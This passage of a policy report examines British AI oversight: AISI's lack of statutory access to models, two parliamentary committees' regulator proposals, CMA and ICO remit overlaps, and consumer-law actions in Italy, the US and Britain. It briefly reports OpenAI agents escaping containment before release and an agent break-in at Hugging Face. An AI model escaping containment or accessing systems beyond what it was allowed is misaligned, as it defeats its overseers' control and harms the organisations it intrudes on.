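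There was some reason to suspect the last of these. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order of June 2026 that provided for the American government to preview new models before anyone else, on a nominally voluntary basis. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) says British officials feared that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington". If so, AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

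The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could still pass a law making testing a condition of supplying a model in Britain. That would probably work for a company with millions of British customers, but less well for a model like Mythos 5.1, because a developer that sells to a short list of partners could leave British ones off it. British organisations might then lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, and the law would not stop an attacker who stole the model from using it.

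A legal power of access would therefore be useful but would not solve the whole problem. If a company refuses AISI access before release, AISI can still test the model once anyone can buy the product, so the refusal may only delay its work. If the company restricts access after release, AISI still needs its cooperation.

### The law that ministers promised

Labour had planned to give at least some of this a legal basis. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July. In its reply to the science committee's report, the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said it would soon consult on proposals. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation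 and Technology Committee report*.

Parliament could have put AISI on a statutory footing without giving it any power to demand a model from a developer. Writing its existence and duties into law would have made it harder for a later minister to close. The government said it wanted to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers.

Ministers did not introduce the law. In December 2025 a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) regretted that there would be no AI Bill that session and asked for a stronger statutory remit for AISI. The government argued, in Narayan's April answer, that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. AISI would supply evidence about the risks, and Westminster Brief reports that the government told the Lords these findings would inform the existing regulators.

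Relying on regulators to act on AISI's findings is sensible where they already have a relevant duty. If AISI found that a chatbot readily produced illegal content, Ofcom might be able to use the finding. But if AISI warned the CMA that a model could help someone grow a pathogen, the CMA would have no power to act.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does give ministers one potentially useful power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal content that AI generates. Rough found that they had not used it by October. The power is not a substitute for the promised law on frontier developers.

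After the summer's incidents, the chair of the science committee wrote to ministers on 4 September, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

The AI minister sounded firmer on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and he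 praised AISI's more than 100 technical experts.

The comparison is a good one, but he described early factory laws that lacked inspectors, whereas AISI has experts with no law to enforce. Narayan's promise did not commit the government to a frontier AI bill, since ministers could always decide that legislation was not yet necessary.

In a letter dated 29 November, AISI's directors told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee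 and control them.

They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter was cautious, and its writers were officials who had seen many of the models. The prime minister acted on it within a day, which is more attention than most regulators get, but it did not change what AISI could require of any company.

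Burnham responded with four principles for international discussion. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside the companies. Finally, governments should try to get the most benefit from AI while limiting the harm.

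He said that even some people at the leading labs had told him intervention was needed. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wanted to use that position to seek an international agreement. That makes sense for models that cross borders easily. But applying the third principle requires access that AISI cannot currently insist on, and an agreement could take years or fail.

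### Two committees and two kinds of regulator

By the time Burnham spoke, two parliamentary committees had called for legislation. Both said Britain needed a new statutory regulator, but they focused on different harms, so the regulators they proposed would do rather different jobs.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was mainly concerned with frontier models. Its inquiry opened on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, followed by representatives of four large developers and then AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth* just five weeks later, on 18 November, though it also drew on earlier hearings and called the report the first in a series.

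The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, and half of them are about finding out what is happening. AISI has no legal right to see models, and no independent body has to verify companies' safety claims. Companies don't have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, or report serious incidents afterwards. Whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal what a company has hidden, have too little protection.

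The committee found three more gaps in control over the models. There were too few rules on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release, the stage at which the OpenAI agents escaped. There was no adequate power to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for releases that a company cannot reverse, such as letting anyone download a model.

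The remaining two gaps are a missing definition of acceptable risk and unclear liability. Without the definition, a regulator with the power to stop a release would have to invent its standard case by case. Unclear liability may also make it hard for victims to get compensation, even when everyone agrees that the model caused the harm.

The committee would keep AISI as a source of expertise and put the new powers in a separate statutory regulator. It wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament and "informed by" research institutions, must decide what risk is acceptable. It also wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Regulators would need time to turn that broad duty into rules engineers could follow.

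The Joint Committee on Human Rights had spent much longer on its inquiry, which it launched in July 2025. It took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before publishing its report on 14 September 2026. Its examples were closer to everyday life and included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason, and face scanning in public places.

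The committee criticised the lack of coordination between regulators. It also warned that people could suffer discrimination or lose their privacy without knowing that AI was involved, and then find that no regulator could help. It wanted an AI Bill that would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and impose strong sanctions. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, described the proposed regulator as a body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain.

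If an employer's software unfairly rejected disabled applicants, the human rights committee's regulator would have a clear interest, even if the underlying model posed no severe risk. The business committee's proposals are better suited to an unreleased model that can help design a weapon but has not yet harmed anybody, because they deal with dangerous capabilities and containment before release. The human rights committee's regulator could cover that model's developer too, but the committee's case for regulation rests mostly on harms to people's rights when others use AI.

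Neither committee's summary proposes taking competition or consumer law away from the CMA. Under the business committee's plan, the CMA would still examine mergers and misleading advertisements, while the new regulator would decide whether a frontier model was safe enough to release. None of the ten gaps concerns market power. But the two regulators would affect each other's work. Halting one company's release could give a rival several months' lead. Requiring expensive safety evidence would burden small developers most, as the CMA warned in 2024. The CMA could usefully advise on those effects without a veto over safety decisions.

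The human rights committee's plan would create more overlap, especially with the ICO, the data protection regulator. If a shop scanned customers' faces without consent, both the ICO and the new AI regulator might investigate. Parliament would have to decide which one led such cases, or the new body might add to the fragmentation it was meant to reduce.

The same committee also complained that powerful developers could pass liability to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often smaller and less able to prevent harm. This is partly a problem of bargaining power, which competition regulators understand well. An AI law could decide who is liable, and the CMA could examine whether a dominant developer had forced unfair terms on its customers.

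### Should the testers also enforce the rules?

If Britain creates new powers over frontier AI, the simplest plan might be to give them to AISI, which already has the experts. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards. A single body could test a model and quickly order the company to fix any serious problem, without having to persuade another regulator that the problem was serious.

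The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, disagreed. It wanted Parliament to make AISI a statutory body but not a regulator, because enforcement could damage AISI's position as an impartial, trusted source of technical advice, according to BABL AI's *Tony Blair Institute Urges Comprehensive AI Legislation*. It accepted that Britain might eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI. But safety standards and the science behind them were still immature, and there was debate about whether to create the regulator soon or wait for a later bill.

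One reason to keep testing separate from enforcement is candour. A company may show AISI an embarrassing weakness if it expects help in fixing it. If the same testers could fine the company or stop the launch, its lawyers might tell the engineers to answer only the questions they were asked, and AISI might learn less despite having more formal power.

The CMA's 2023 review gives some reason to doubt that this effect would be overwhelming. Developers and other businesses gave the CMA evidence even though it is an enforcer. But they were mostly describing markets and business practices, which is easier than handing over an unreleased model with its filters switched off.

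Recruitment is another reason. AISI competes for staff with companies that can pay far more, and it attracts people partly by offering research on the newest models. Enforcement would mean more legal procedure and more time spent defending decisions against appeals. The business committee credited AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and "its access to talent", and wanted to protect both. Some researchers might leave a regulator, but one that could guarantee access to every new model might attract others.

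There is also a scientific reason for AISI to advise rather than regulate. An adviser can say that a new test suggests a danger but that it isn't sure. A regulator that stops a product has to defend its decision, so it may prefer tests that are well established and easy to repeat. Models change every few months, so those could be the wrong tests.

But companies can easily ignore AISI's advice. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argued that AISI could neither compel companies to engage nor act when it found a serious risk. He thought the 2024 case for regulation had relied on hypothetical capabilities that had since arrived. The missing tests of Mythos 5.1 strengthen his argument, because AISI did not get access despite having worked with Anthropic for years without becoming its regulator. Trust can improve cooperation, but it can't guarantee it when a company has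 a strong reason to refuse.

Because AISI sits inside government, it can reach the prime minister quickly, but its influence depends on his interest, and Parliament may find it harder to hold the institute to account. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, the Commons business committee complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A regulator with statutory duties would have to explain its decisions more openly, and ministers would find it harder to overrule quietly.

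In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed dividing the work. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute praised AISI's technical ability but found AISI "disconnected from regulatory action". Its proposal is close to what the business committee later recommended, and seems better than making AISI do everything. The regulator could require a company to provide the model, and AISI could test it and report the results.

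Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would not fully protect companies' candour, however. If AISI had to pass everything to the regulator, companies would treat its testers as inspectors. But if it could keep everything confidential, the regulator might approve a model without knowing about a danger AISI had already found. Parliament could require AISI to report serious risks and any failure to fix them, while letting it keep minor weaknesses and early experiments confidential. Companies would still hold some things back, but the regulator could at least insist on seeing the model.

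## Privacy and publishers' content: when remits overlap

If Parliament created a new AI regulator, some cases would concern both that regulator and the CMA. Competition regulators have met this problem before, because large technology companies raise questions of privacy and copyright as well as market power. Germany's competition regulator relied on data protection law in a case against Facebook, and the EU's Court of Justice then explained how the regulator had to work with data protection authorities. In Britain, the CMA gave publishers more control over how Google uses their articles in AI summaries, but left copyright to the government.

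### The German case against Facebook

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition regulator, decided in 2019 that Facebook (now Meta) had abused its dominant position. Users had to accept terms that let the company collect data about them from its other services and from their visits to outside websites and apps, and link it to their Facebook accounts. A law firm's summary on LexBlog describes the abuse as collecting and processing data without users' freely given consent. The Bundeskartellamt told Facebook to stop combining data from sources beyond the social network, according to a commentary on the business news site PYMNTS.

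Facebook charged its users nothing, so the Bundeskartellamt could not object to high prices. But a company without serious rivals can also demand more data than people would otherwise give. To show that Facebook had demanded too much, officials needed a standard for how much is acceptable, and competition law does not contain one.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal reason to process personal data. One possible reason is the person's consent. A passage of the GDPR, quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), says consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without some disadvantage. Somebody whose friends were all on Facebook could refuse its terms only by staying off the site and losing contact with them there.

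Ribera Martínez (2023), in *The Court of Justice Kicks Around the Dichotomy*, traces the legal basis of the decision to a "constitutional balancing of interests" in German law, which here meant weighing the company's interests against its users' rights. Ribera Martínez also discusses causation. A small website can break the GDPR too, so the Bundeskartellamt needed to connect the breach with Facebook's dominance.

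Meta challenged the decision, and in 2021 a court in Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice whether a competition regulator could judge compliance with the GDPR. EU law makes independent data protection authorities responsible for enforcing the GDPR. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. Meta's European base is in Ireland, so a German competition regulator had ruled on a matter that the Irish privacy authority would normally handle.

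### The duty to consult

The Court answered on 4 July 2023. A competition regulator may find that a dominant company's terms break the GDPR where that finding is "necessary to establish the existence of such an abuse", according to the text of the ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a database entry from the EU's fundamental rights agency. But the regulator also has a duty of "sincere cooperation" with the data protection authorities. In practice, it has to go through these steps:

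1. The competition regulator checks whether it needs a finding on data protection to prove the abuse. If it can prove the abuse without one, it should leave the GDPR alone.
2. It looks for an existing decision by a data protection authority on the same terms or similar ones. If there is one, the competition regulator cannot depart from it.
3. It must consult the data protection authority if it is unsure what an earlier decision covers, or if the authority is already examining the same or similar terms. It must also consult if nobody has examined the terms and it believes they break the GDPR.
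4. The two bodies work out whether the competition regulator should wait for the data protection authority to decide. If the authority does not object, or does not reply within a reasonable time, the competition regulator may continue.
5. The competition regulator decides whether the company has abused its dominance and, if so, orders a remedy under competition law.

If the Irish authority had already found Facebook's terms lawful, the Bundeskartellamt would have had to accept that finding, but it could still have argued that the data gave Facebook an unfair advantage over rivals. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* explains that a competition regulator remains free to draw its own conclusions under competition law.

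The Court also ruled that users can validly consent to a dominant company's terms, but that its dominance is an important factor in judging whether they did so freely, and that the company must prove they did. A data protection authority may therefore need to understand market power, which competition regulators know more about.

Parona (2024), in *Addressing the Interplay Between Competition Law and Data Protection Law*, described the ruling as a shift from keeping the two fields separate to treating them as complementary. The commentary on PYMNTS called the coordination rules more remarkable than the main result. Brook and Eben, in *Case C-252/21 Meta Platforms V. Bundeskartellamt*, argued that the Court had missed a chance to clarify how EU competition law relates to national laws. Their criticism matters for AI safety because a country might write its own safety law, whereas the GDPR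 applies across the EU.

In its formal ruling, the Court did not specify how long a "reasonable time" is, or what happens if the data protection authority objects but then takes years to reach its own decision.

### Could the same steps work for AI safety?

The ruling does not bind the CMA, because Britain had left the EU by then, but Parliament could adopt a similar procedure. The procedure would work fairly well if a safety regulator already existed and had a law to apply, but Britain has neither. The EU is closer to having both, since its AI Act puts safety duties on developers of the most capable models.

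Suppose the CMA accuses a dominant AI developer of unfairly refusing to let rivals build on its best model. The developer replies that access would be dangerous, because rivals could get round its safeguards. The CMA can't decide the case without assessing that claim, so the first step of the Court's procedure is easily met. At the second step, officials would find no earlier decision to follow, because AISI does not rule on whether a model is lawful.

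The CMA could still consult AISI, and it should. It wouldn't need a new law to ask for advice.

The rule about silence would cause more trouble. A data protection authority that does not reply has at least had the legal power to investigate. AISI might have nothing to say because the company never let it see the model, as happened before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1. If the CMA treated that silence as permission to continue, it could order a company to share a model that no independent expert had examined. A regulator can usually correct a mistaken order about data terms, but it can't take back knowledge that an attacker has already gained from a model.

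For an order of this kind, the CMA should wait for an answer. But then a developer could delay the case indefinitely by refusing to give AISI access to the model. A better rule would start the deadline when AISI receives the model. It would also give the developer a reason to cooperate, by letting the CMA reject a safety defence if the developer refused to hand the model over.

In the Facebook case, the Bundeskartellamt used data protection law to accuse the company, whereas an AI developer is more likely to use safety to defend itself. Competition regulators have good reason to be suspicious of such defences, but they can't dismiss them all. A safety body could tell them whether the danger is real and whether a less restrictive safeguard would deal with it.

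Competition regulators in some countries will have nobody suitable to consult. They could hire outside experts, though the experts' opinions would have no legal force as a standard. The regulators could also state their safety assumptions openly, as the CMA could have done in 2023.

### Google's AI summaries

The CMA met a different kind of overlap in its work on Google. Its 2023 review had excluded publishers' survival and compliance with copyright law, but three years later the CMA returned to publishers with a new legal power. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets it designate a very powerful firm as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for the firm's conduct there. It designated Google in general search in October 2025.

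Google's crawler, a program that reads web pages, collects articles for its search results. Google can also use the articles in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and in other AI products such as Gemini. Publishers want to appear in search because it brings them readers, but they are less keen on AI summaries that give readers the answer without a visit to the publisher's site. A publisher can't easily avoid the summaries by withdrawing from Google search, because it would lose the ordinary search traffic too.

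The CMA proposed rules in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. Its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), addresses three problems: publishers had too little choice over the use of their content in AI, too little information about that use, and no assurance that Google would credit them properly.

Google must now offer controls that let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features and its wider AI services. The controls cover training, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and grounding, in which an AI system looks up content and bases its answer on it. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to choose page by page, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations but leave its recipes available for AI summaries.

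Google must not push publishers down the ordinary search results for using the controls, or get round their choice by paying somebody else to crawl their sites. It may still use open-source datasets that contain their articles, and it does not have to remove content already in its models.

Google must explain how it uses publishers' content and give them figures for how often it appears in AI features and how often people click on it. It must also let publishers see which visitors came from an AI feature, so they can judge what those visits are worth. Finally, Google must take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach the source.

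In a summary from August, also called *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA gave Google until 3 December to comply with most of this and three more months for the page-level controls. Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year. The CMA considered making Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, as many publishers wanted, but thought this would be about as effective as the controls and more expensive.

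A late change to the requirement shows how a competition regulator's priorities can differ from a safety body's. The CMA had proposed that Google measure and disclose how often its AI answers were factually accurate. It dropped the disclosure of accuracy figures, partly because AI answers can't always be completely accurate, and partly because only Google would have had to publish such figures. That might have put Google at a disadvantage, since people couldn't have compared its figures with its rivals', and the CMA had no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. Google must still explain how it tries to ensure and measure accuracy.

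This makes sense as competition policy. But a user who follows a wrong summary gets hurt even if every rival would have given the same answer. A safety body would probably first ask how often the summaries were wrong and how much harm the errors did, then request figures from all the companies.

### What remains for copyright law

The CMA did not answer the copyright question of whether AI developers may copy protected work to train their models without permission or payment. It called its controls "a standalone requirement which is independent of policy on copyright", and noted that the government was still working on that policy. It promised to keep the requirement under review so that it and copyright policy would not produce inconsistent results.

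A copyright owner has rights against anyone who copies the work unlawfully, whatever the copier's size. The CMA's requirement, by contrast, applies to one company because of its unusual power over search. That company must let publishers withhold their content from its AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such duty under the requirement.

The International Centre for Law and Economics told the CMA that this unequal treatment risked creating two tiers of rights, with heavier duties for Google and only general copyright law for everyone else. Google complained that it could face heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals. Both are right that the rules are unequal, but Parliament intended this. The Act gives the CMA power over designated firms because Parliament thought their position justified extra rules.

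Several publishers wanted Google to ask permission before using their work in AI, but the CMA only required Google to respect a refusal. Under an opt-out system, a small publisher that never hears about the opt-out has its work used by default. Choosing the default for all AI developers is a question for copyright policy, and the CMA was sensible to leave it to ministers.

The CMA also put off the question of payment. It expects the controls to help publishers negotiate, since they can now withhold something Google wants. But some publishers told it they might not dare to opt out, because AI Overviews are so prominent. The CMA said it would bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" if needed. The British Copyright Council titled its account of the decision *Tender steps in the right direction*, which seems a fair description for publishers who mainly want to be paid.

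Copyright law might not solve the payment problem either. Two respondents to the consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, argued that an EU copyright directive gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, but that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined this right. They favoured compulsory licensing. If they are correct, a government that gave publishers strong rights might still need the CMA to make them effective. The CMA can improve publishers' bargaining position, but it can't decide what rights they have over their content.

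### The ICO and the ten developers

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, supervised AI developers without needing to show that any of them was dominant. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise companies that make foundation models. It chose 11 of them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data, as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

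On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the eleven firms had made changes or promised to make them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO is examining how Grok's operators process personal data and whether the system can produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

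The ICO told developers to identify a lawful basis for using personal data in training, explain what they do with it, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The companies promised clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether they keep these promises.

Data protection law applies to small companies as well as large ones, so the ICO could approach ten developers at once, while the CMA's publisher rules bind only Google. But the CMA imposed detailed legal duties with deadlines and reports, while the ICO mostly obtained commitments. The ICO does have stronger powers, as its treatment of xAI shows, and that probably made the other companies more willing to cooperate.

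The ICO had a clear mandate and the right expertise, but it was still limited by the law it enforces. It acknowledged that current training methods make it hard to comply with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. For example, developers who gather huge amounts of text from the web are likely to collect some especially sensitive data by accident, such as information about health or religion. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains that none of the legal conditions for using such data fits model development neatly, and calls this "a known problem without a solution". A competition regulator would have been no better able to solve it.

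The ICO has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent tests and uses of AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," said Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation. The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents and is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

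These enquiries bring a regulator with legal powers closer to severe AI risk than the CMA has come. But the ICO's interest depends on personal data. It can investigate if an escaped agent reads customer records, but it may have no case if the agent damages a power station's control system without touching anyone's data, although that could be much worse.

The ICO ran this programme alone, but it has also worked with the CMA through the DRCF. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* sets out the two regulators' shared positions on open and closed models. Joint work was useful there because how a company releases a model affects both competition and people's control over their data. The ten developers' privacy notices raised no comparable competition issue.

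### Mandate creep, or one act that breaks two laws?

Critics of cases like the one against Facebook worry that regulators will use them to extend their mandates. If a competition regulator can rely on privacy law because a company is dominant, it might later rely on employment or environmental law against the same company, and could end up enforcing the law in general against big businesses. Parliament gave the job of enforcing those laws to other bodies, which have their own experts and procedures. A company might also face two investigations over the same conduct and get different instructions from each regulator.

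One act can break two laws. A haulage firm that makes its drivers work all night may break both employment law and road safety law, and road safety inspectors can act even though employment law also protects the drivers. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) stresses that competition regulators do not replace data protection authorities and do not monitor or enforce the GDPR. They may assess GDPR compliance only as part of a competition case, and they must follow the data protection authority's decisions.

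The CMA works under a different kind of limit. The Act requires any rule it makes for a designated firm to serve one of three aims and belong to a fixed list of permitted types. The CMA matched each part of the publisher requirement to an item on that list and assessed whether the benefits justified the costs. The permitted types are fairly broad, so mandate creep is still possible, but a court would have definite criteria to check a rule against.

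A useful test is whether the complaint would still make sense if the company were small. A small social network with Facebook's terms might break the GDPR, but people who disliked the terms could more easily go elsewhere. A small search engine could demand publishers' articles for its AI summaries, but publishers could block it without losing many readers. Much of the harm in both complaints therefore comes from the large company's power, which gives a competition regulator a good reason to be involved.

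Most severe AI risks fail this test because they do not depend on the developer's market power. A model that helps someone grow a pathogen is just as dangerous if it comes from a start-up. The CMA would have a better case if a dominant developer's contracts forbade business customers from reporting safety faults to AISI, because customers might accept that term only if they had no alternative supplier.

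## Consumer law applied to AI harms in Italy, the United States and Britain

A competition regulator that also enforces consumer law can use it against a company without showing that the company has market power. A two-person start-up that misleads its customers breaks the law just as Google would. Regulators can therefore address some safety problems, because AI companies make claims about how reliable and secure their products are, and people can get hurt when those claims are false. Regulators in Italy, the United States and Britain have all used consumer law on AI companies since 2023.

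### From a misleading claim to a remedy

Suppose a company advertises an AI assistant that tells people whether their medicines are safe to take together. The company knows the assistant misses one dangerous combination in ten, but mentions this only on page 30 of its terms.

In Britain and the EU, officials would start with what the company said and left out, then ask how an average consumer, who is reasonably informed and attentive, would understand the advertisement. The law doesn't assume that this person reads page 30. If the company had aimed its advertising at children or another vulnerable group, officials would consider an average member of that group. They could act before anyone was poisoned, but they would need to show that the claim or omission was likely to change a decision, such as whether to buy the assistant.

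Officials could then accept the company's promise to correct the advertisement or order the company to stop. They could often seek a fine too, though its size and the procedure vary widely between countries.

The United States has a similar test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC can also act against an "unfair" practice, even if the company misled nobody, if it shows that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. British and EU law can also cover practices that mislead nobody, because it requires traders to show "professional diligence", which roughly means the care that consumers can reasonably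 expect.

So a warning doesn't always protect a company. If the medicine assistant's mistakes could kill people and patients had no way to spot them, a regulator could argue that selling it was unfair however large the warning. But this would be much harder than checking an advertisement against the facts, because officials would have to decide how accurate such an assistant ought to be.

In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Evolv, which sold security scanners to schools and claimed that its AI could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC did not need to write a safety standard for weapons scanners, because it could hold Evolv to its own advertising.

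### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. On 16 June 2025 it announced an investigation into DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had become very popular that January. The AGCM suspected that DeepSeek was not warning users clearly, immediately and intelligibly enough that the chatbot could hallucinate, or make up false answers.

The AGCM's case against DeepSeek concerned the lack of an adequate warning that its chatbot may invent answers. Without one, a user could rely on a fluent but invented answer when choosing a treatment or signing a contract. The AGCM did not need to prove that the chatbot made more mistakes than its rivals, or that any particular user had suffered.

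The AGCM didn't need to define a market in the DeepSeek case either, and market share was irrelevant. Meta's dominance in messaging, by contrast, was central to the competition case the AGCM opened the next month against Meta for building its AI assistant into WhatsApp.

The AGCM announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case after accepting DeepSeek's commitments to make its warnings about hallucinations clearer, more immediate and easier to find. The commitments are binding, but the AGCM did not decide whether DeepSeek had broken the law. If the company breaks them, the AGCM can reopen the case and fine it up to €10 million.

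This was a respectable result for less than seven months' work, particularly against a company based in China. DeepSeek had told Italy's privacy authority early in 2025 that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, but a few months later it was negotiating with the AGCM over the wording of its warnings.

The benefit to users may be small, though. A warning does not make any answer more accurate, and people tend to stop noticing a message they see every day. It helps people who can check the answer elsewhere much more than those who use the chatbot because they can't afford a doctor or a lawyer. DeepSeek's commitments concerned general warnings. Error rates for particular kinds of question would be more informative, but harder to measure and explain.

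DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models. Another company that builds a chatbot on one of them will have to write its own warnings, because the commitments bind only DeepSeek.

### The FTC and the chatbot makers

The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023, two years before the AGCM acted. It became public that July, when the Washington Post published the FTC's 20-page demand for documents. Officials wanted to know where OpenAI got its training data, how it tested its models and how well people understood the reliability of ChatGPT's answers. They also asked for complaints about false or disparaging statements the chatbot made about real people, and about a March 2023 bug that let some users see other users' information.

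The FTC was examining whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices, and its inquiry covered damage to reputations. A man whom ChatGPT falsely accuses of fraud may never have used it, bought anything from OpenAI or read its advertising. The FTC was therefore at least prepared to ask about harm to people who were not OpenAI's customers.

The FTC also had the legal power to demand the answers, at a time when AISI did not yet exist. But in the two years after the demand leaked, the FTC announced no charges against OpenAI from this investigation. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

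The FTC followed the same plan in December 2025 when it withdrew an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write customer reviews. It had finalised the order only a year earlier, and Congress had not changed the law since. The FTC said that its original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation. A regulator with a broad power like "unfairness" has a lot of discretion, so enforcement may be quite different after an election.

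Child safety turned out to be a subject on which the new leadership wanted to act. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. (Instagram belongs to Meta but received its own order.)

The FTC asked how the companies:

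- make money from users' engagement;
- develop and approve the chatbots' characters;
- test for negative effects, before and after launch;
- limit harm to children and enforce age limits;
- tell users and parents about the risks;
- use or share what people reveal in conversation.

A safety body would want to know most of this too, but a competition and consumer regulator is especially well placed to ask the question about money. If a company earns more when a lonely teenager talks to its chatbot for five hours, officials have good reason to examine its safeguards closely.

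The FTC sent the orders under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study. The orders did not accuse anybody of breaking the law, but the FTC can later use what it learns in enforcement. Such studies can take years, and companion chatbots could change a great deal in that time. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff published their report in September 2024.

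Some companies changed their products soon after the orders. Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Parents had already sued the company over harm to their children, so the FTC's orders were not the only pressure on it. AI Directory's *Lawsuits Regulators Treat AI Chatbots Like Unsafe Products* describes how these lawsuits often combine claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Unlike an FTC study, a lawsuit can lead to damages for an injured family.

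State officials have also become more prominent. In July 2026 a group of state attorneys general told companies in a joint statement that laws on consumer protection, privacy, civil rights and competition already apply to AI, according to CLEAR's *US attorneys general*. EPIC, an American privacy group, had taken a similar position in late 2025 in a guide to using existing laws against chatbots that harm children and teenagers. It wrote the guide with three former federal officials, including Sam Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, and argued that regulators need not wait for laws specific to chatbots.

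The attorneys general are probably right that existing law applies when a chatbot gives false information about its features or mishandles a child's data. It is much less certain that the law covers every harmful conversation. The joint statement shows companies what to expect from prosecutors, but judges will have to decide questions such as when a design that encourages emotional attachment becomes unfair.

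### Meta launches Muse in Britain

Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, giving British regulators their first big test with a consumer AI agent. A chatbot mainly answers questions, while a personal agent can also act for its user, for instance by booking or buying something. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Muse had already passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada.

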